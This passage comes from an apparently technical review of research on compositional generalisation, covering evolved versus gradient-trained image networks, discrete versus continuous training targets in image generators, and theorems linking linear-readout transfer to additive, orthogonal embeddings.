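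Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network drew each image by taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the parents' weights and wiring. Kumar and colleagues took three of the resulting networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce each picture. The trained networks' pictures were nearly identical to the originals.

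Because the only input is a position, a researcher can display a unit's activation at every position as an image. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, whereas the trained skull network has irregular patterns in all 12 hidden layers and symmetry only in the output. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the evolved networks, one weight changes how far the skull's mouth opens and another swings the apple's stem. In the trained networks, most such changes distort the whole picture.

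One objection is that they looked at individual units, while a network may store tidy features along other directions. To check this, they used principal component analysis, which re-expresses each layer along its directions of greatest variance. The trained skull network then looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. Changing weights along random directions gave the same contrast, and so did standard networks with only ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). These checks don't cover every set of directions, but they make the objection much less plausible.

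The experiments are good evidence that identical outputs can come from very different representations. *Learning the identity (2026)* finds something similar in a simpler setting, where networks trained to reproduce their input often do so with individual layers that are far from copying it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II (2025)* gives a theoretical interpretation, in which two representations can agree on all the observed data but disagree after an intervention.

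These experiments bear less directly on compositional generalisation, because every kind of input was in the training data and no combinations were unseen. A single fixed picture also gives a network no examples of mouths and eyes varying separately, so little in its training favours representing them separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that more varied examples could help, and stress that the evolved networks became well organised without them. But those networks had ancestors that produced many other pictures, with symmetric patterns appearing long before the skull, and people chose among variants at every generation. This history gave the evolved networks information about useful variation that the trained ones lacked.

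### Whether gradient descent is to blame

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all gradient descent has this effect. They cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's type of evolutionary algorithm with the finished pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

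Two later papers try to get better representations from gradient descent on the same pictures. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and then retrained the network. They scored each network by the share of its nonzero weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. Their best pruned networks scored 0.18 on the skull, 0.28 on the butterfly and 0.24 on the apple, compared with 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 for the evolved networks. Networks pruned to the same size by standard methods scored zero. For each picture, scores peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

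These results show that wiring and depth matter, but the score is an imperfect measure of compositionality. A network scores higher if its output is robust to small changes in its weights, whether or not it has separate parts for separate concepts.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the original hypothesis, added a second network trained to compress the first one's activations. The first network must do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress. On the butterfly, this produced more symmetric units, but the results varied with the random starting weights, and the successful networks drew the small body slightly less accurately.

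They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round at 97. With 97 numerators and 96 denominators, there are 9,312 problems, and a small transformer trained on half of them. Transformers often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the held-out ones, a delay known as *grokking*. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the new method.

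This is a large gain on unseen combinations, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent leaves networks with bad representations. All eight networks trained with neither technique also generalised eventually, after a median of 1.255 million steps. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights cut the 98,000 steps to between 33,000 and 41,000. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any pressure towards fewer dimensions, even without a learned model of good structure.

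### From small image networks to large models

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull network as an analogy for a large model, and support the analogy mainly with examples of large models behaving inconsistently. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but could not do the same for an ape's hand.

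Such failures are compatible with fracture, but they don't establish it. A model with a single mechanism for addition would also fail on chickens if an earlier stage passed it the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues add that later training may remove the visible errors but leave the fracture in place, as in the skull network. If so, correct behaviour can't refute the hypothesis either, and settling the question requires evidence from inside the models.

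Some of that evidence supports them. They cite work showing that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each apply only in a certain range, and an analysis of the Othello model that found many rules specific to particular squares. One of these rules updates three squares when a player has just moved at A4 and the two squares beside it are occupied. Yet linear probes for "mine" and "yours" work almost perfectly on this model, so a clean linear readout can exist even when the calculations are fragmented.

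Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues count against this as a general explanation. The features in their networks were independent by design and each had one direction, but the networks still used superposition because they had fewer dimensions than features.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, provide the clearest evidence that ordinary gradient descent can learn to represent parts separately. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden processes. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens, so the input was a local code with an arbitrary label for each combination. Tracking the joint state of all five processes would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process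 separately takes 10. When the processes were independent, about 10 dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint code would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The transformers represented the five processes in subspaces at right angles to each other.

Networks wide enough for the joint code gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, the transformers still learned the separate representation first and added dimensions later.

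The contrast with the skull network may come from the data. Shai and colleagues' sequences varied the five parts in many combinations, while the skull network had only one picture to reproduce. Kumar and colleagues expect that enough varied examples might unify a fractured concept, and worry most about subjects where examples are scarce. The transformer experiment can't show whether that worry is justified, because its tokens are arbitrary labels. If a token never appeared in training, the network couldn't infer from its label which five outputs it stood for.

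## Does training on discrete targets make recombination harder?

Shai and colleagues' transformers learned to represent five hidden processes separately, even though their only task was to predict arbitrary token labels. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, however, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) report that image generators trained to predict token labels were much worse at recombining concepts than those trained to predict continuous values.

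"Discrete" can describe at least three parts of such a system, and the evidence differs for each:

- **Concept values** are discrete if a concept has separate settings, like circle and triangle, rather than a continuous range, like hue.
- **An internal code** is discrete, or *quantised*, if the network replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list.
- **A training target** is discrete, or *categorical*, if the network learns to pick the right item from a list, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability that the network gives to the right item.

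### Two image generators and a small blue triangle

Farid and colleagues mainly compare two generators, MaskGIT and DiT. Both work on images compressed by a separate network, the tokeniser, which turns an image into a small grid of vectors and can turn the grid back into an image. One type of tokeniser, the VQ-VAE, quantises the vectors by choosing each one from a finite list, so a grid of entry numbers (tokens) is enough to describe the image. MaskGIT learns to fill in missing tokens. DiT, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from the vectors, so its targets are continuous.

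In the main experiment, each image shows one circle or triangle, which is red or blue and large or small. The generator receives the requested shape, colour and size as input. The training set contains 1,500 images each of large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one concept (small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles). Four training combinations are the minimum that additivity requires for three concepts with two values each. Of the four unseen combinations, the small blue triangle differs from the nearest training combination in two concepts, and the others differ in one. An additive network would embed the small blue triangle at the sum of the embeddings of the small red circle, large blue circle and large red triangle, minus twice the embedding of the large red circle.

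Classifiers then check the generated images, and an image counts as correct only if all three values are right. The table gives the percentage of correct images. The models in the last two rows generate an image piece by piece in a fixed order.

| Model | Training target | Training combinations | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | token identities | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| DiT | continuous values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
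| piece by piece | token identities | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| piece by piece | continuous values | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |

Choosing all three values at random would give 12.5% accuracy, so MaskGIT's 0.7% on small blue triangles reflects a systematic error. Longer training, deeper networks and different learning rates did not fix it. Filling in tokens in random order, instead of starting with those MaskGIT is most confident about, reduced its average accuracy on unseen combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%. The usual order therefore probably doesn't cause the error by committing the model to familiar combinations too early.

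The gap also appeared on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes in which Farid and colleagues used ten colours, three shapes and eight sizes. Training covered 190 of the 240 combinations. DiT scored 100% on every group of unseen combinations, while MaskGIT scored between 59% and 79% on those one change away and 30% on those two changes away. DiT succeeded even though all the concept values were discrete, so discrete values alone don't prevent recombination.

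The evidence from real images is weaker. For CelebA faces, Farid and colleagues generated 100 images of a combination two changes away and looked up the most similar real face for each. That face had the requested combination for 27% of DiT's images and 21% of MaskGIT's, a difference too small to mean much with 100 images. With the five most similar faces, the figures were 36% and 16%.

They also trained a continuous and a categorical version of a driving-video model on data with no right turns by day or left turns at night. The real clip most similar to the generated video matched the intended combination in 47% and 43% of cases for the continuous version, compared with 18% and 14% for the categorical one. Chance is about 17%. But the categorical version was also much worse on familiar combinations, where it scored 2,321 on a standard measure of distance from real video, compared with 730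 for the continuous version. Some of the gap may therefore reflect worse video prediction in general.

### Changing one design choice at a time

MaskGIT and DiT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues added two intermediate models:

| Model | Fills in masked parts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | yes | token identities |
| GIVT | yes | a probability distribution over continuous vectors |
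| MAR | yes | continuous vectors, by removing noise |
| DiT | no | continuous vectors, by removing noise |

MAR recombined concepts well despite using masking, so masking doesn't explain MaskGIT's weaker recombination. Recombination improved most from MaskGIT to GIVT, and less from GIVT to MAR. Farid and colleagues show these results as learning curves without exact final accuracies, but there are exact figures for a similar comparison of the piece-by-piece models. Discrete and continuous targets gave about equal accuracy on training combinations, but continuous targets raised accuracy on small blue triangles from 6.2% to 46.9%.

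By the end of training, DiT recombined concepts about equally well with either tokeniser, although with a VQ-VAE this ability appeared more abruptly and was more sensitive to the learning rate. The image experiments give only limited evidence about quantised codes, because DiT received the VQ-VAE's vectors from before the quantisation step. In the video experiments, which test quantised codes more directly, DiT received the tokens themselves, each converted to a learned vector, and still generalised.

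MaskGIT receives tokens and GIVT receives unquantised vectors, so switching from one to the other changes the input as well as the target. Farid and colleagues treat input and target as one design choice because each objective is defined only for its own kind of data. Their experiments are good evidence that the categorical set-up hurts recombination, but they don't fully separate the effects of the targets and the inputs.

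Continuous targets aren't enough either. The continuous piece-by-piece model was still 50 points behind DiT on small blue triangles. Diffusion models also fail when training covers too few combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) finds that their accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more combinations are held out, especially for spatial relations. It adds that earlier successes used single objects and dense coverage. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images.

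### Simplified and missing labels

In the experiments with coloured shapes, DiT normally received the exact hue and size of each object. When Farid and colleagues replaced these values with binary labels such as "blue" and "small", DiT failed on some unseen combinations. These labels discard information because the objects labelled "blue" vary in hue. In Shapes3D, each colour is a single hue, so a colour label specifies the hue exactly.

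Missing labels harmed recombination more. When Farid and colleagues removed each label from the training data with a probability of 10%, DiT usually failed to recombine concepts, even though it received every label at test time. It often drew a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one. A likely reason is that every triangle in training was large and red, so the model could learn to infer red from the shape whenever the colour label was missing.

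Text descriptions have both problems. When DiT received CLIP embeddings of text instead of exact values, its accuracy on small blue triangles fell from 96.9% to 48.4%. When the training descriptions also left out some concepts, it fell to 1.6%, close to MaskGIT's 0.3% under the same conditions. Part of this decline isn't specific to recombination, since text also lowered DiT's accuracy on training combinations to about 75%. DiT still did much better than MaskGIT on combinations one change away, at 62.5% against 19.9%.

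### Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT

If categorical targets are the problem, adding a continuous target should help. Farid and colleagues gave MaskGIT a second objective, based on a method called JEPA. The network still predicts tokens, but it also uses its hidden vectors for the visible parts of an image to predict the hidden vectors for other parts. The second objective penalises the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors.

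This improved accuracy on unseen combinations, particularly those two changes away, but it was still lower than the continuous models' accuracy. In the video experiments, accuracy on the combination two changes away ranged from 26% to 56%, depending on which layers had the extra objective. Farid and colleagues chose the layers by comparing accuracy on this same combination, so the 56% figure is probably somewhat too high.

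The extra objective also made the network's neurons more specialised. Farid and colleagues identified neurons that mattered for colour and switched them off. With the extra objective, accuracy fell by 38 points on combinations that differed in colour but by only 5 points on those that differed in shape. In the ordinary MaskGIT, it fell by 18 and 15 points respectively. Neurons that mattered for shape showed the same pattern.

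### Is the lack of distances between tokens to blame?

Farid and colleagues point out that token identities have no *metric structure*, meaning that the token numbers don't show which tokens are similar. Suppose the right token represents a red patch, and the network gives it a probability of 0.7. The cross-entropy loss is then −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, whether the remaining 0.3 goes to a slightly darker red or to green. If the target is continuous and the loss is squared distance, a prediction that is slightly too dark has a much smaller loss than one that is partly green, so the loss reflects how close a wrong prediction is.

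They hypothesise that this smoother feedback makes it easier for a network to keep concepts separate, while pressure to choose exactly the right token can cause it to lose them between input and output. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, and they acknowledge that they are only speculating about the mechanism. For example, the JEPA result could also occur because any additional prediction task improves the hidden vectors. A more direct test would keep the continuous targets but assign each token a random vector, so that distances no longer reflect similarity. If the hypothesis is right, most of the advantage should disappear.

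They also cite theorems that guarantee recombination for smooth functions of continuous variables. These theorems don't cover token prediction, but as Farid and colleagues note, categorical models might still be able to recombine concepts.

There is good evidence that categorical training can produce the relevant structure. A network has a separate vector for each token, so it can learn which tokens are similar even if the loss doesn't encode this similarity. In the experiment by Shai and colleagues, each token combined five outputs, three with three possible values and two with four. Representing these outputs separately takes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and after training the table of token vectors had about 12 significant dimensions. The network had therefore placed tokens with shared outputs in related positions. Recurrent networks gave partly similar results.

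In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for classification. They assume that each class has a centre on a sphere, that examples scatter around these centres, and that different points on the sphere produce different images. If there are enough well-spread classes, a network that reaches the minimum possible cross-entropy recovers each image's position on the sphere, up to a linear transformation. The result also holds when every training image has its own label, so the labels don't need to be meaningful. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a similar theorem and adds that the guarantee covers only the hidden variables that affect the classification.

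A linear transformation preserves addition, so if the hidden variables combine concepts additively, the network's embedding will too. This counts against any general claim that categorical targets destroy additive structure. But the theorems describe a perfectly trained network under an assumed model of the data, so they don't guarantee that a network trained on four of eight combinations will generalise to the other four.

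### Discrete codes that help recombination

Quantised codes have often helped with recombination, but in several of these studies the training target was continuous. An early example is *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022), which compares two kinds of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. *Disentanglement* methods encourage each coordinate of the compressed vector to represent one concept. In *emergent language* methods, one network encodes the image as a short message of discrete symbols, and another reconstructs the image from the message.

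Xu and colleagues trained emergent-language and disentanglement models on 10% of the combinations in dSprites, then fitted linear readouts with few labels and tested them on the other 90%. With 100 or 500 labels, the emergent-language model generalised better than the disentanglement models. Stronger pressure towards disentanglement made generalisation worse.

However, linear readouts did poorly on the symbols themselves. The advantage appeared in the continuous vector that the second network computed from the message. Generalisation also got worse when Xu and colleagues fixed the length of the messages and removed the randomness in choosing symbols, which made the model similar to a VQ-VAE. Quantisation alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit.

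How a network assigns its symbols also affects how well it generalises, as with the arbitrary and compositional codes for coloured shapes. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) finds that a language is very likely to generalise if each position in a message refers to a separate part of the input. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) reports that quantising the messages between parts of a network improved generalisation in several architectures.

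Quantised codes also vary widely in how well they support recombination. *COMiT* (2026) tests image tokenisers by training probes to recognise pairs of objects that never appeared together in the probe's training data. Its best tokeniser scores 45.3%, against 39.1% for the best earlier one and about 6% for the worst. All of these codes are discrete, so the differences must come from other aspects of the tokenisers and their training.

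Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025), in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, describe each image with 512 discrete tokens and use them to guide a diffusion model. To blend two images, such as a dog and a plate of pasta, they take each token at random from one image or the other. The blends were more diverse than those from averaged continuous embeddings, scoring 13.2 against 9.6 on a measure of variety. But the comparison favours tokens, because random selection gives many blends of the same two images, while averaging gives only one. The diffusion model also receives the average of the 512 token vectors, so the discrete code reaches it as a sum of continuous vectors.

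A harder case for the claim that categorical targets hurt is Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*. Their generator predicts masked tokens, as MaskGIT does, but they run it separately for each requested condition $c_i$ and combine the results. For a next state $s'$ of the partly completed image $s$, the combined score is

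$$\log P(s' \mid s) + \sum_i w_i \big[\log P(s' \mid s, c_i) - \log P(s' \mid s)\big]$$

where the weight $w_i$ controls the strength of each condition. Each bracket is the change that one condition makes by itself. The rule assumes that the conditions are independent once the image is known, so it leaves out interactions between them.

When asked to place objects at three given positions, this method had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 68.6% for a diffusion model whose outputs were combined in a similar way. It also produced scenes with six to eight objects after training on scenes with at most five. On a harder dataset involving relations between objects, it still failed 85.7% of the time with three conditions. The systems differ in many ways besides their targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results do show that a model trained on categorical targets can support recombination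 if the sampling procedure combines the concepts by addition. MaskGIT, in contrast, had to combine all the concepts inside the network.

### What this implies for language models

Language models are trained on discrete targets, but their hidden states are continuous. At each step, the model computes a vector and scores every possible next token with a linear readout. The geometric account applies to these vectors, so discrete outputs don't rule out additive representations. It is less clear whether continuous targets would make such representations easier to learn.

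Farid and colleagues report a preliminary test with Llama 3.2. The model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to a target number. One rule set the target to 12 or 24, and another doubled the value of red cards. The model was trained on problems that used one rule at a time and tested on problems that used both. It solved 4.9% of the test problems with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, where it writes out its intermediate steps, and 12.3% with COCONUT, which keeps those steps as continuous vectors. These are averages over three training runs and 500 problems.

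This test compares two forms of reasoning rather than two kinds of training target, and the model answers in tokens in both cases. The score also depends heavily on arithmetic. In one failed example, the model applied both rules correctly, converted the cards to 4, 3, 12 and 8, and aimed for 24, but its expression, (12 + 8) + (4 × 3), equals 32. It failed only to find a solution, such as 12 × 4 − 8 × 3. Farid and colleagues give no success rates for problems with a single rule, so COCONUT may simply be better at card puzzles.

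## When generalisation requires additive, orthogonal representations

Additive embeddings make recombination possible, and Uselis and colleagues (2026) argue that under standard training they are also necessary. If readouts trained on part of the grid work reliably on all of it, the embeddings must be additive, and changing one concept must move them at right angles to changing another. Linear representations would then be a consequence of compositional generalisation, not just something researchers observe in networks. The argument depends heavily on what "reliably" means.

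### Three requirements

The theorem concerns an encoder whose weights are frozen, so each combination $c$ has one fixed embedding $z_c$. A researcher picks a set $T$ of training combinations and trains a linear readout $h_T$ on their embeddings. Its score for value $j$ of concept $i$ is $h_T(z)_{i,j}$. Since the researcher could have picked other sets, the theorem considers a whole family of allowed training sets and makes three requirements:

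- *Divisibility*: every combination has a decision region. For each $c$ there is some point $z$ at which the readout predicts $c_i$ for every concept $i$. If no point counted as both blue and a circle, the readout could never identify a blue circle.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any allowed set is correct on the whole grid, so that $\arg\max_j h_T(z_c)_{i,j} = c_i$ for every allowed $T$, every combination $c$ and every concept $i$.
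- *Stability*: readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities, $p_i^{T}(j \mid z) = p_i^{T'}(j \mid z)$. If one training set leads to a 90% probability that a picture shows a cat, so must all the others.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the main result rests on transferability and stability. Divisibility matters separately because it sets a minimum number of dimensions.

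Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper covers $k$ concepts with two values each, a linear readout, and training by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The allowed training sets must be one of these families:

- all sets of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, which is just over half the grid
- all sets of $1 + k$ combinations that consist of an anchor and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one concept

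With six concepts, these training sets contain either 33 or 7 of the 64 combinations. The main training set of Farid and colleagues is of the smaller kind, with a large red circle and three variations that each change one concept. With two concepts, both families consist of every set of three combinations.

If the three requirements hold across the whole family, then there are concept vectors for which

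$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

The first equation is additivity, with the constant absorbed into the concept vectors. The second is cross-concept orthogonality. Uselis and colleagues prove this only for concepts with two values, and use the natural extension to more values when they measure pretrained models.

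### The proof for two colours and two shapes

The proof uses the link between gradient descent and maximum-margin readouts shown in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). The training points nearest to a maximum-margin boundary are its *support vectors*, and each side has at least one. We scale the colour readout so that blue support vectors score +1 and red ones score −1.

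1. **Colour scores don't depend on shape.** When the blue circle is missing from training, the blue square is the only blue point. It must be a support vector, so it scores +1. When the blue square is missing, the blue circle scores +1 for the same reason. By stability, both training sets give the same readout, so this readout gives +1 to both blue shapes. Leaving out each red shape in turn shows that it gives −1 to both of those. Similarly, the shape readout gives +1 to both squares and −1 to both circles.
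2. **The colour weights point along the shortest path between the colours.** This is a standard property of maximum-margin readouts. If the blue square is the only blue training point, the path runs from it to the nearest point $p$ on the line segment between the two red shapes. If the red square is the only red training point, the path runs from it to the nearest point $q$ on the segment between the two blue shapes. The readout is the same in both cases, so the paths have equal lengths and opposite directions: $p - z_{\text{blue square}} = z_{\text{red square}} - q$.
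3. **The path joins objects of the same shape.** Apply the shape readout to this equation. Both squares score +1, so the scores of $p$ and $q$ must add up to 2. Each point lies between a square and a circle, so neither can score more than 1. Both therefore score exactly 1, which means that $p$ is the red square and $q$ is the blue square.
4. **The steps match and are perpendicular.** The step from the red square to the blue square is now $2w/|w|^2$, where $w$ is the vector of colour weights. The same argument for circles gives the same step, so the embeddings are additive. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shape step is at right angles to $w$ and therefore to the colour step.

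The same argument works for more concepts. Uselis and colleagues write it out for training sets of $1 + k$ combinations, but it also applies to the larger sets, because such a set can contain every red combination and a single blue one.

They also prove the converse for concepts with two values. If the embeddings are additive and the steps for different concepts are perpendicular, then every allowed training set produces the same readout, and this readout is correct on the whole grid. The difference between any blue embedding and any red one, or between averages of blue and red embeddings, is the colour step plus some multiple of each other concept's step. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding perpendicular steps can only make this difference longer, so the shortest possible difference is the colour step alone. A training set contains this shortest difference if it includes two combinations that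 differ only in colour. The smaller sets include such a pair by design. The larger ones must include one because the grid consists of $2^{k-1}$ such pairs, and $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations can't all come from different pairs.

### An additive grid with slanted axes

The following embeddings are exactly additive but not orthogonal:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (0.2, 1) | (1.8, −1) |
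| **blue** | (−1.8, 1) | (−0.2, −1) |

Going from red to blue adds (−2, 0) for both shapes, and going from square to circle adds (1.6, −2) for both colours. The angle between these steps is about 129°. The readout $x + 0.8y$ separates the colours perfectly, since it is +1 for both red shapes and −1 for both blue ones.

Suppose the blue circle is missing from training. The closest red point to the blue square is the red square, 2 units to its right, so the maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, $x = -0.8$. The blue circle is at $x = -0.2$, on the red side, so the readout gets its colour wrong. The fourth-corner rule explains the error. The blue square is 1 unit inside the blue side, but changing a square into a circle moves it 1.6 units towards red. The perfect readout also separates the three training points, but with a margin of only 0.78, compared with 1 for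 the vertical line.

If the blue square is missing instead, the maximum-margin boundary is $x + 0.8y = 0$, the perfect one. The result depends on which cell is missing:

| Missing from training | Colour boundary | Predicted colour |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | $x = -0.8$ | red (wrong) |
| blue square | $x + 0.8y = 0$ | blue |
| red circle | $x + 0.8y = 0$ | red |
| red square | $x = 0.8$ | blue (wrong) |

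Additivity determines where the missing embedding goes. Orthogonality makes the maximum-margin readout correct there whichever cell is missing.

A change of coordinates can also remove the slant. If we replace $x$ by $x + 0.8y$ and keep $y$, the four points become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of the square from the earlier worked example. Maximum-margin training then succeeds whichever cell is missing. So whether it succeeds depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues' warning about angles would suggest.

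### Earlier theorems don't need right angles

Most earlier theorems give sufficient conditions, and they often allow a different way of learning. *Compositional Risk Minimization*, the paper by Mahajan and colleagues, assumes that the images $x$ of a combination $c$ follow an *additive energy distribution*:

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)} \exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(x, c_i)\Big)$$

The energy $E_i(x, c_i)$ measures how badly an image fits one concept value, and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The energies can be almost any functions of the image, so this assumption doesn't require a network's embeddings to be additive. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, and the fourth-corner rule then applies to the log-probability of every image:

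$$\log p(x \mid \text{blue circle}) = \log p(x \mid \text{blue square}) + \log p(x \mid \text{red circle}) - \log p(x \mid \text{red square}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every image, and its value is fixed because probabilities must add up to 1. A model of this form that matches the three seen distributions must therefore match the fourth. Mahajan and colleagues prove this for every combination in the *discrete affine hull* of the training set. Each combination can be written as a list with a 1 for every value it has and a 0 for every value it lacks. A combination belongs to the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the training combinations' lists, with weights that add up to 1. For the blue circle, the weights are +1, +1 and −1.

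This method can handle the slanted grid. If images scatter around each of the four points in round clouds of equal size, their distributions have the required form whatever the angle between the steps, because the centres are additive. The readout constructed in Proposition 4.1 doesn't need right angles either, and *Beyond Decodability* proves a similar sufficiency result for linear representations. Recombination therefore doesn't require cross-concept orthogonality in general, although maximum-margin training does.

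*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) studies the decoder, which turns hidden variables into an image. If the image is a sum of parts that each depend on a separate group of variables, a model that has learned the parts can also render unseen combinations of them. The paper's experiments confirm that the additive form is crucial. Mahajan and colleagues consider this form restrictive because each combination produces only one image and the parts can interact very little. For example, an image is no longer a sum of its parts when one object hides part of another.

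Farid and colleagues discuss two more theorems, which concern continuous hidden variables such as position. One requires the training data to fill an open region, with enough variation in the other variables at each value of a given variable. The other requires the training points that share a value to form one connected piece. A grid of separate values has no open regions, so these theorems don't apply to it directly.

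### Maximum margin and gradient descent

The theorem applies less directly to gradient descent than its statement suggests. Soudry and colleagues prove their main result for readouts without a constant term. If gradient descent trains a constant $b$ like the other weights, it converges to the readout that minimises $|w|^2 + b^2$, subject to every training point scoring at least 1 in the correct direction. Uselis and colleagues instead use the ordinary maximum-margin readout in their proof, which minimises $|w|^2$ alone.

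This difference can reverse the predictions. In the slanted grid without the blue circle, gradient descent with a trained constant converges to the boundary $x + 0.4y + 0.4 = 0$, which correctly puts the blue circle on the blue side.

It can also fail on an orthogonal grid. If the earlier square is moved 2 units to the right, the red square is at (3, 1), the red circle at (3, −1) and the blue square at (1, 1), with the blue circle missing from (1, −1). The ordinary maximum-margin boundary is $x = 2$, which classifies the blue circle correctly. Gradient descent with a trained constant instead converges to $x - y = 1$, which puts the blue circle on the red side. The penalty on $b$ favours boundaries near the origin, even when their margin is narrower. The converse therefore fails for this form of gradient descent unless the grid is suitably centred. For additive, orthogonal embeddings centred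 on the origin, both versions give the same readout. Strictly speaking, the theorem and its converse apply to maximum-margin readouts with no penalty on the constant.

Convergence is also slow. The distance to the limiting direction after $t$ steps is typically proportional to $1/\log t$, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes roughly a million steps. Soudry and colleagues stress that this limit is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive training methods such as Adam can have a different one. Uselis and colleagues trained the probes for their own split comparisons with Adam, for 1,000 passes through the data.

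Soudry and colleagues' result also implies that the weights grow without limit, so the probabilities at all correctly classified points tend to 0 or 1. Stability, taken literally, would then barely constrain how confident the readouts are. The proof avoids this problem by comparing readouts on the ±1 scale, though it only needs the boundaries to coincide. The lone blue point must be as far from the boundary as the nearest red training point, and vice versa, so if the boundary is shared, all the combinations must be equally far from it.

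### How much stability builds in

Most of the result follows from exact stability. The first step of the proof shows that each concept's score takes only two values on the whole grid. Since the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, the embedding must already be additive in every direction that affects a readout. Uselis and colleagues prove this separately for concepts with any number of values, without assuming anything about training. The maximum-margin argument adds orthogonality and extends additivity to any remaining directions.

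The argument for stability is that, without it, boundaries could pass arbitrarily close to the embeddings and change completely with the training set. In further examples, a linear readout classifies a grid perfectly although its embeddings aren't additive. Some of these grids score as low as 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect additivity.

Those examples concern readouts for the full grid, so they leave open whether transferability alone would force additivity. A small change to the original square shows that it wouldn't. The red square stays at (1, 1), the red circle at (1, −1) and the blue square at (−1, 1), but the blue circle moves from its additive position, (−1, −1), to (−0.5, −1). Whichever cell is missing from training, the maximum-margin readouts classify its colour and shape correctly. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is $x = 0$, $x = 0.25$ or $4x + y = 1$, depending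 on which cell is missing. Compositional generalisation in the ordinary sense of correct answers on unseen combinations therefore doesn't require exact additivity, even if it must succeed for every missing cell.

Uselis and colleagues expect stability to hold only approximately in practice, and leave that case to future work. Part of the answer seems to follow from their proof. Suppose that, on the ±1 scale, the scores from different readouts agree to within $\varepsilon$ at every embedding. Each score is then within $\varepsilon$ of +1 or −1, so the scores of the four corners can depart from the fourth-corner rule by at most $4\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, interaction changes the predicted score by at most 0.2, while the boundary is 1 away from the ideal score. Approximate stability would therefore limit the interactions that affect the readouts, but this calculation does not limit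 interactions in other directions.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, estimate how a gradual loss of alignment affects a probe. They take the direction that separates red squares from red circles and use it to classify blue shapes. If the blue shapes' scores have a roughly normal distribution, the error rate is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|u_{\text{blue}}|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

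Here $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the step between blue circles and blue squares, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the shape steps for red and blue objects. If the blue step is four times as long as the spread, the error rate is 2% when the two steps are parallel, 16% when their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular.

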